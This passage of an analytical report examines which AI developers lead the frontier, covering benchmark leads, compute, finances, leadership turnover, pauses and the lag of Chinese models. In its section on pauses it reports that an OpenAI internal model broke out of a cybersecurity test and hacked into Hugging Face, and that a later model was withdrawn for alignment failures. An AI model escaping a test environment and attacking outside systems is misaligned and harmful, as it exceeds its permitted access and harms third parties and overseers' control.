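Google's position shows how quickly a gap can close. In early September its newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, 12 points below GPT-6 Astra. Six weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon was three points below Astra. Google was probably already training a much larger model while the public ranking showed only a small, cheap one, since it can hardly have done eight months' worth of research in six weeks.

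OpenAI may already have retaken the lead with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched on 17 November, though the model seems to have had no ECI score by early December. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. However, the two scores cover different sets of tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's model attempted all 122 tasks, while Fable's score covers 113 because the leaderboard dropped nine that involved a fallback model.

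That result is weak evidence about the ECI anyway. OpenAI puts the new model 5.2 points above the old GPT-6 Astra on the same exam, so the old Astra was already 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2 there, even though it is five points behind on the ECI. In early December, thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but thought it had become less useful in many ways, and was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic and OpenAI are close enough that which one is ahead depends on the test.

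### Compute and money

A company needs a great deal of compute to stay at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. None of these suppliers rents its whole fleet to one customer, so the total number of chips Microsoft has is a poor measure of what OpenAI can use.

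Google DeepMind uses only some of Google's chips, so crediting it with all of them would overstate its computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides Google's fleet between DeepMind, the company's other products and outside cloud customers. One of those customers is Anthropic, a rival of DeepMind.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 had the processing power of about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. Clawdbytes (2026), a site that summarised Epoch's analysis, gives OpenAI about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power OpenAI had disclosed. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's own chips, called TPUs, at almost 4 million H100-equivalents,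 so DeepMind probably had around 2 million. Even with Meta included, the five best-equipped laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

Those numbers are a year old, and the market is changing quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through 2026, the world's stock would have more than doubled since Epoch's estimate, and the shares could be quite different. Shipments of TPU compute from Broadcom, which makes the chips for Google, doubled in a single quarter of 2026. It is unclear which laboratory benefits most, because Anthropic was also planning to buy many TPUs.

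Anthropic's accounts give the best view of what it costs to stay at the frontier. According to Asianet Newsable, the filing for its share offering shows revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.6 billion a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. The filing also lists about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year.

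At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year. That is slightly less than the payments due in the next 12 months, and the company has other expenses to cover. The full commitment equals about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic raised roughly $105 billion by selling shares, not counting those its founders sold, which would cover about a year and a half of payments at next year's level. Its plan depends on revenue continuing to grow very fast. If growth stalls, it would have to renegotiate or raise more money, and its place at the frontier would be in doubt. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory can draw on their parent companies' profits, so they are better placed to survive a bad year.

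The suppliers also own parts of the companies they supply. After the offering, Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.7%, worth about $159 billion and $147 billion at the offering price. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the offering, and Microsoft also owns a large part of OpenAI. If Anthropic reaches transformative AI first, Amazon and Google's combined stake will be more than five times the 5% set aside for the proposed public fund.

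Google's shares in Anthropic don't give it control, though. Its stake consists of Class N shares, and the Class N shares sold to private investors carry no votes, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. The two companies should therefore count as separate actors in estimates of who will be first, but as partly overlapping ones in estimates of who will get the money. Google's power as a supplier of rented chips may matter more than its shareholding, since a company that rents chips from a competitor could find them harder to get as the stakes rise.

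### The effective number of contenders

Five companies are in the table, but a race between one favourite and four outsiders is much more concentrated than a race between five equals. Economists measure this by squaring each competitor's share, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total:

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Five companies with equal shares give an effective number of 5. Two companies with shares of 90% and 10% give 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, because the smaller one gets little weight.

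Each company's share can be measured by compute or by time spent at the top of the ECI, and the two measures give very different results. For compute, the table below uses 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 2 million for DeepMind. The figures for the other three companies are assumptions, chosen to keep the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI below 4 million and the total for all five below half of the world total. For time at the top, the table counts the days in the year to 9 November 2026 on which each company had the highest-scoring released model. Google led for 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, Anthropic led from 9 June until GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and OpenAI led the rest of the time.

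| Company | Compute at end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of compute | Days at the top | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 25% | 256 | 70% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (assumed) | 17% | 86 | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 29% | 23 | 6% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 1.0 (assumed) | 14% | 0 | 0% |
| Meta | 1.0 (assumed) | 14% | 0 | 0% |
| Effective number | | 4.6 | | 1.8 |

The compute figure doesn't depend much on the guesses. Assuming 1.5 million for Anthropic and half a million each for xAI and Meta lowers it to 4.0. Treating all the chips in China, about a tenth of the world's total, as one more contender raises it to 5.6. The time figure depends more on the period chosen. If the period starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), OpenAI led 84% of the time and the effective number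 is 1.4.

Time at the top gives a smaller number because only the leader on a given day gets credit. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June with a score of 162.5, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's margins of error for the two models overlap almost completely, but Anthropic got full credit for the next 86 days. A fairer count would split each day's credit according to the odds that each model is the most capable. Epoch now publishes such odds, and gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so a day with those two in front would count as 0.72 for OpenAI and 0.28 for Anthropic.

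Compute has the opposite fault, since it counts a company's resources whether or not the company uses them well. The figures also combine research and training with inference, which means running finished models for customers. A company with a popular product may therefore have less compute left for building its next model than a smaller company with few users.

If transformative AI is close, time at the top predicts who will reach it first better than compute does. If it arrived next spring, the first to reach it would almost certainly be a company whose models are already at or near the top. Over five years, compute is probably the better predictor, because a company with plenty of chips and mediocre models has time to hire better researchers or copy better methods, while a company with good models and no chips can't make much progress.

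The choice greatly affects the coverage rate. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most substantial pledges, account for 94% of the days at the top but only 42% of the five companies' compute. Someone with no view on timing could average the two sets of shares, which gives OpenAI 47%, Anthropic 20%, Google 18%, and Meta and SpaceX 7% each, with an effective number of 3.2. These shares cover only five American companies and assume that next year will look like last year.

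### Models that the public can't see

The estimate depends on who first possesses a transformative system, but the ECI covers only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI says it has no data on models that companies use only internally for the benchmarks it runs itself. The company with the best model may therefore not rank first.

This probably happened in April 2026, when only selected partners had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch's table of general scores doesn't include it. The best Anthropic model in the table that April was Claude Opus 4.7, with 156, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 162, so OpenAI appeared comfortably ahead. But on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165 and the standard version of GPT-5.5 scored 162. Some of those cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests, and a model can be better at hacking than at everything else. Still, if Mythos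 Preview was the best model overall from the middle of April, Anthropic took the lead about eight weeks earlier than the public record shows. Its share of the year would then rise from 24% to 39%, OpenAI's would fall to 55%, and the effective number would go from 1.8 to 2.2.

Other delays in 2026 were shorter or harder to measure. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public 13 days later. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing OpenAI's safety report, notes that the company's staff used GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI says Astra is the first model it has deployed externally to reach "High" on its scale for AI self-improvement, which tracks how much a model could help to build better AI. That wording doesn't rule out an unreleased model having reached "High" earlier. A company could use such a model to speed up its own research for months without any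 change in its public score.

The companies know more about their own positions than outsiders do. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic runs a private version of the ECI with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that the results aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public scores. Anthropic can therefore compare an unreleased model of its own with its rivals' released ones, but it can't test the models that OpenAI and Google haven't released.

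Hidden models could change the order only to a limited extent. At 14 points a year, holding a model back for two months hides about 2.3 points of progress. In October, five released models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of one another, so any of the three companies could have been in front with a model it had held back that long. To be the real leader in July, Meta or SpaceX would have needed an unreleased model about seven months ahead of its public one, or even further ahead if the leaders were also holding models back. An estimate should therefore spread the probability more evenly among the top three than the number of days each spent at the top suggests, without moving much of it to the other two.

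## How often the leader changes

OpenAI and Anthropic held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for nearly all of the past year. Their lead helps predict who will reach transformative AI first only if the ranking lasts until then, and so far it has seldom lasted long. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place after GPT-4, starting with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and ending in June 2026. Half of them lost it within about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and no later model has led for even 100.

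### Counting companies instead of models

Companies make the pledges, so the relevant changes are those between companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead, but in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another, which leaves nine in which the lead passed to a different company. The table below lists those nine, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, and adds the two changes since.

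| Company | Took the lead with | Date | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
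| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 67 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Unfinished |

The median company kept the lead for 84 days. OpenAI has led 81% of the time since GPT-4 came out, and it has always regained the lead after losing it, usually within three months. Of the 21 models that have held the record, 14 came from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and two from Google. Epoch AI notes that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

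Anthropic may have had first place to itself for only eight days. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195*, within days of the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, that the new model matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI. The figure is second-hand and may be provisional, and a tie doesn't count as a change of leader here.

Some of the other changes are doubtful too, because Epoch counts any increase in the score, however small, as a new record. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, though the margin of error on each score was several points. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported Epoch's announcement that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points in one later calculation, while Fable 5 led by 0.8 in another. If GPT-5.5 Pro was the better model, Anthropic's summer lead lasted two days, from the release of Fable 5.1 to that of GPT-6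 Astra, instead of 86.

Which company leads also depends on the index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a composite score called the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows the two models tied on that index in September, whereas OpenAI took the ECI record outright that month. In November, Fable 5.2 took first place on the Intelligence Index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rather than from OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The leader in a given week differs between the two indexes, but the same three companies are at the top of both. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the mid-November Artificial Analysis scores as 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

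### A simple model of turnover

How much is today's lead worth if transformative AI is a year or more away? A small model gives a rough answer. Suppose that a leading company loses the lead at a constant rate *λ* per month, and that a company without the lead wins it back at another constant rate. Over a long period the company will then be in front for some fixed share of the time, *π*. A company that leads today starts with a 100% chance of being the leader, and this chance falls towards *π* as time passes. After *t* months it is:

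chance of leading = *π* + (1 − *π*)e^(−*λt*/(1 − *π*))

The formula covers both a company that never lost the lead and one that lost it and regained it. The exponent contains *λ*/(1 − *π*) rather than *λ* because returns to the lead also help erase the effect of the starting position.

The lead passed from one company to another 11 times between the start of 2024 and 9 November 2026, a little over 34 months, which makes *λ* about 0.32 a month. If the three companies that have led are equally strong in the long run, *π* is one-third. The first column of figures below uses these values. The other two assume that the lead changes half as often, or much less often.

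| Months from now | *λ* = 0.32 | *λ* = 0.16 | *λ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| 3 | 49% | 66% | 87% |
| 6 | 37% | 49% | 76% |
| 12 | 34% | 37% | 60% |
| 24 | 33% | 34% | 44% |

If the lead keeps changing hands at the observed rate, today's leader has a 34% chance of being ahead a year from now, compared with 33% for a company picked at random from the three. Leading now therefore improves a company's chance of reaching transformative AI first if it arrives this winter, but hardly at all if it arrives in 2028.

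One of the model's two large assumptions is that a company's chance of losing the lead stays the same however long it has held it. If that were true, the median time in the lead should be about 69% of the average. The 11 completed leads lasted 121 days on average, which implies a median of 84 days, and the actual median is 84. The match is partly luck with so few cases, but nothing in the record suggests that a company becomes harder to dislodge the longer it leads.

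The rate is uncertain, but this doesn't matter much. Starting the count at GPT-4's release, to include its unusually long lead, gives a *λ* of 0.25. Leaving out Anthropic's leads in early 2024 and the summer of 2026, which both began with a margin of less than a point, removes four changes and gives 0.20. Even at that rate, the leader's chance of being ahead a year later is only 35%.

The assumption that the three companies are equally strong is a much more serious problem. Since the start of 2024, OpenAI has led for 76% of the days, Anthropic for 20% and Google for 4%. If those are the long-run shares, OpenAI is the clear favourite to lead on any date more than a few months away, whoever leads today. The chance that either OpenAI or Anthropic leads at a distant date is 67% with equal shares and 96% with the historical ones. Because these two companies have made the most substantial pledges,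 the choice of shares could move the coverage rate by almost 30 percentage points. How often the leader changes does not help determine which shares to use.

For dates more than a year away, the average of each developer's share of compute and share of time at the top (47% for OpenAI, 20% for Anthropic and 18% for Google) is probably a better starting point than either share alone. OpenAI's 76% share of time at the top owes a good deal to one breakthrough, the reasoning models of September 2024, and it led for less than half of the five months from June to November 2026. Compute share is also an imperfect guide, because Google has had more compute than either rival but has led for only 39 days.

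### Whether only three companies can lead

All six changes of leader since March 2025 have been among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that doesn't mean no one else can lead. By the same reasoning, an observer would have concluded in January 2024 that only OpenAI could lead, and in January 2025 that only OpenAI and Anthropic could. Two of the 11 changes gave the lead to a company that had not held it since the index began.

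Google is the best example of a comeback. In May 2023 its PaLM 2 was more than 11 points behind GPT-4. Google took the lead 22 months later with Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost it after 16 days, and retook it in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI regained the lead 23 days later with GPT-5.2. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had paused projects outside the company's main business to put more people on its models. Altman said Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's performance measures less than he had feared. By September 2026 Google had fallen well behind again, and in October Gemini 4 Argon closed most of the gap.

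Meta came close to the lead and then fell well behind. In July 2024 its open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B was one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nine months later its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, was 11.6 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta responded by hiring heavily for a new laboratory and moving away from open weights. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg had published an essay in 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning its largest open model in favour of a closed one. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, cut the gap to six points.

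Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, rose faster than any other developer. Musk started it in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's o3-pro on the ECI. The margins of error overlap so much that Grok 4 may have been the best public model for the four weeks before GPT-5 appeared. xAI used an enormous amount of hardware to get there. Epoch speculatively estimates that Grok 4 used over seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, and thinks it was probably inefficient for its size. xAI has not come as close to the lead on the ECI since. It looks stronger on the other index, where Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the start of September, five points below Fable 5.1.

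| Company | Closest approach to the ECI frontier | Points behind | Newest model scored by September 2026 | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | 0.6 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 | 7.3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 2.5 | Mistral Medium 3.5, April 2026 | 19.2 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small, July 2026 | 12.3 | Inkling-Small, July 2026 | 12.3 |

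The table compares each model with the best one available on its release date. The August models from Meta and xAI are about 18 points behind Fable 5.2, which is more than a year of progress, although both companies may have better models by now.

New laboratories are harder to judge. Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in 2023, and within about 15 months it came within 2.5 points of the frontier. It has since fallen 19 points behind. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, whose first scored models came out in July 2026, about nine months behind the frontier. In November Artificial Analysis scored the company's Inkling 2 Mini at 20, but that is a small open-weight model that isn't meant to compete with flagships. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, and Epoch had scored none of its models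 by September. A laboratory that plans to release nothing until it has succeeded would not appear in a public index.

One new laboratory, Anthropic, did take the lead, a little over three years after its founders left OpenAI in 2020. But catching up was much cheaper then. A start-up trying to do the same today would have to match rivals that have committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute.

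If each change of lead had a 10% chance of going to a newcomer, and the lead changed roughly four times a year, the chance of a new leader within 12 months would be about one in three. But a newcomer might lead only briefly, as Google did both times, and it would have to be ahead when transformative AI is reached. If that is a few years away, 10% seems a fair estimate of the chance that an American company outside the three gets there first. That figure is a judgement, somewhat below the combined 14% for Meta and SpaceX that comes from averaging compute with time at the top. If transformative AI arrives within a year, 2% or 3% would be enough.

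### What economists expect of research races

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, usually with two firms racing for a patent. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, show that a tiny head start can end the contest. If each firm can see how far the other has got, the leader can match any burst of effort by its rival and still finish first. The rival can only lose money by carrying on, so it gives up immediately, and the leader no longer has any reason to hurry.

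The result changes if the follower can jump ahead. This can happen when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because the follower may be ahead before the leader notices. It can also happen when the work has several stages and a lucky discovery at one of them puts the follower in front. In both cases the follower has a reason to stay in the race, and competition remains fierce.

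*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race with many steps in which effort makes success more likely but never certain. Under its assumptions, the leader tries harder than the follower because it needs fewer further successes to win, so a lead tends to grow. Both sides try hardest when they are close, which fits OpenAI's reaction to Gemini 3.

Both conditions for leapfrogging exist in AI. Companies keep their best models private for weeks or months, and progress has come partly through distinct breakthroughs. The largest lead since the start of 2024 followed one of these breakthroughs. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was 7.5 points ahead of any other company's best model, which is over six months of progress at the current pace. Google overtook OpenAI 15 weeks later, which is evidence against the idea that leads naturally grow.

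OpenAI lost its advantage so quickly mainly because others could copy the method. Several laboratories had reasoning models within months of o1, according to Epoch AI, and some used several times less training compute than OpenAI had. But copying usually only lets a follower catch up. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would spend those months improving its own. To overtake the leader, a company has to add something new, which takes compute, because laboratories use most of their compute for experiments.

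This may explain why two theories that seem to conflict each fit part of the record. The three companies that have led each have enough compute to test new ideas at full scale, so they often leapfrog one another. Mistral, which had much less, went from 2.5 points behind to 19, much as Harris and Vickers would predict. Meta fits less neatly, because it had plenty of compute and still fell back after Llama 3.1. A company evidently needs more than hardware to stay competitive.

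The patent models also leave out the revenue that lets followers stay in the AI race. A firm that loses a patent race gets nothing, but the second- and third-best AI developers have large revenues while the race is still on, so they can pay for another attempt. Google and Meta can pay for several out of their other businesses.

### Whether automated AI research would end the turnover

The strongest reason to expect the past pattern to break is that AI could take over AI research. A company with a better model would then make faster progress towards the next one, so its lead would keep growing. Whichever company was ahead when this began might stay ahead.

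The size of the effect depends on how much faster the leader works than its rivals. If a leader starts three months ahead and its AI makes its research 20% faster than the follower's, it gains 0.2 months of progress every month and is 5.4 months ahead after a year. Rivals have closed larger leads than that. If its research is twice as fast, it is 15 months ahead after a year, a lead that no rival has ever closed. If AI sped up research equally at every leading company, all of them would produce new models more quickly, and the lead would probably change more often instead.

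There is some evidence that the process has started. Anthropic said in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a model can lead a task without making the whole programme much faster. More than 1,290 employees of leading laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that the industry is close to automating AI research, according to Zvi's summary in *AI #179 Part 1*. The signatories can see internal results that outsiders can't, though many also have a financial interest in the technology's success.

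The ECI gives a weaker hint. Epoch's trend predicted a record of about 168 for early November, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues raise the possibility that AI's contribution to research is speeding up progress, but warn that the score is a single data point. If OpenAI did match that score eight days later, whatever pushed Anthropic above the trend had done the same for its main competitor.

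Other evidence suggests that automation is still far from deciding the race. In Epoch AI's trial of leading models on its own staff's work, Mantell and Stewart report, the models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis. They fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which is much of what a research leader does. Automated researchers, like human ones, would need compute for their experiments, so a company could have thousands of them idle for lack of chips. In April 2026 Epoch described the gains from AI in AI research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected this to change within a few years.

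Turnover hasn't slowed either. The lead changed companies three times from June through November 2026, compared with about two changes expected in six months at the average rate since 2024. The difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that turnover is speeding up, but a lasting lead should have produced fewer changes.

Automating AI research seems more likely to leave weaker companies behind than to put one of the strongest three far ahead. A company with more chips can run more copies of a better model, so its lead over companies with fewer chips could grow even if each company's share of compute stayed the same. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models close to the frontier and a great deal of compute. To pull far ahead, one of them would need a large advantage in research speed that the other two could not copy.

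A reader can put this into the turnover model by mixing two cases. Suppose there is a 25% chance that automation soon makes leads durable, with *λ* at 0.05, and a 75% chance that turnover continues as before. Today's leader then has a 40% chance of leading in a year, up from 34%. Raising the chance of durable leads to 50% gives 47%. If leads become durable in 2027 and transformative AI arrives in 2029, the first column of the coverage table should describe who is likely to be ahead in 2027 rather than in 2029.

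### Pauses at single companies

In 2026 several leading developers stopped or delayed work that their rivals continued. A company that pauses falls behind one that keeps the average pace by about 1.2 ECI points a month. The top companies are often within three points of each other, so a pause of one to three months can be enough to lose the lead.

The pauses so far have been too short or too limited to change which developer leads. In late June, the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 because of cybersecurity risks. Hashim writes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the same worries had kept Anthropic from deploying Fable earlier that month. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and it scored 1.4 points below Fable 5, so it would not have taken the lead even without the delay.

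OpenAI's other interruptions followed an accident. In July one of its internal models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, which at the average pace would mean about half a point less progress. In the autumn OpenAI withdrew what would have become GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. Zvi's *AI #188* reports both the withdrawal and Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon. To stay ahead of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to beat its predecessor by more than five points, or four months of average progress. The withdrawal alone therefore probably didn't keep OpenAI from leading in November.

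Cancelling a release hardly changes a company's chance of reaching transformative AI first, because its researchers can still use the model and learn from it. Stopping training or destroying a model does set the company back. According to Zvi, OpenAI did the latter when it permanently deactivated the model that had attacked Hugging Face.

Who gains from a longer pause depends on who takes part. If OpenAI alone stopped for three months, Anthropic would almost certainly be ahead at the end. The chance that the leader has stated an intention to share benefits would hardly change, but the chance that it has set aside equity to do so would fall, because Anthropic's stockholders still seem not to have approved its fund. If both companies stopped for three months, Google, which was three points behind in October, would gain about 3.5 points on them. Meta and xAI could catch up only if all three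 stopped for much longer. The most safety-conscious developers are the most likely to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused or delayed most visibly and also have the firmest pledges, so caution by one company can raise the chance that a developer without a pledge reaches transformative AI first.

A pause by every leading developer at once would avoid this, because it would leave their order more or less as it was. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a pause, and Zvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. A pause would also give the pledges longer to lapse. At a lapse rate of 10% a year, a one-year pause would reduce a 73% chance that a pledge survives until transformative AI arrives to 66%.

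## How far Chinese and open-weight models lag

Every company that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index so far is American. The estimate assumes that Chinese laboratories have made no benefit-sharing pledge, so any chance that one of them reaches transformative AI first lowers the coverage rate. Published estimates of their lag in 2026 ranged from weeks to most of a year. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that America's lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Four months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Some of that range reflects real changes, but much of it comes from people measuring different things.

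### Months behind, months to catch up, and points

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure a lag. A backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. Here *lag* means the backward-looking kind unless the text says otherwise, because it depends only on models that already exist, while the forward-looking kind is a forecast.

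Suppose the leader's best model scores 170 on the ECI after gaining a steady 14 points a year, and the follower's best model scores 163. The leader passed 163 six months ago, so the lag is six months. The forward-looking lag depends on how fast the follower improves from now on:

| Follower's future gain per year | Lag today | Time to reach 170 | Time to overtake a leader still gaining 14 a year |
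|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6 months | 8.4 months | Never |
| 14 points | 6 months | 6 months | Never |
| 20 points | 6 months | 4.2 months | 14 months |

All three followers have the same lag today, but only one ever overtakes the leader. The slowest takes 8.4 months to reach 170, the leader's current level, so its lag grows to 8.4 months. By then the leader is at almost 180.

The gap can also be measured in points or per cent. In the example, the follower is seven points below the leader, or about 4%. The percentage is arbitrary because the ECI has no natural zero. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would score 70 and 63, and the gap would be 10%.

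### What evaluators have measured

The longest series comes from Epoch AI. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, it calculated the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and never fell below four. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old.

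In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested so far, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, and two were not public. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were about 12 times V4's.

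DeepSeek itself estimated the lag at three to six months. The benchmark results in its technical report suggested a shorter one. CAISI interpreted them as showing that V4 matched American models that were only two months old.

GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, did better in CAISI's tests. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released it in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that in cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier.

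*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed on cybersecurity like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The best open-weight model on the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. The two leading closed models scored 171.

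Epoch AI also uses the general index to measure the lag of open-weight models from any country. The lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. This average is based on a lenient test, in which an open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average rises to six months.

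According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between the best US and Chinese models at 15% early in the year, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily, a state newspaper, calls this the lowest gap on record. Yet the same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March, so the two organisations were evidently measuring different things.

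| Source | What it compares | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general index, daily average | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general index, daily average | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4, company's own statement | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 months |
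| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall and cyber | June to July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, estimated ECI score | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| China Daily, citing Bloomberg Intelligence | Best Chinese and American models | September 2026 | About 3%, not a length of time |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
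| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, a projection | Late November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

### Why the figures disagree

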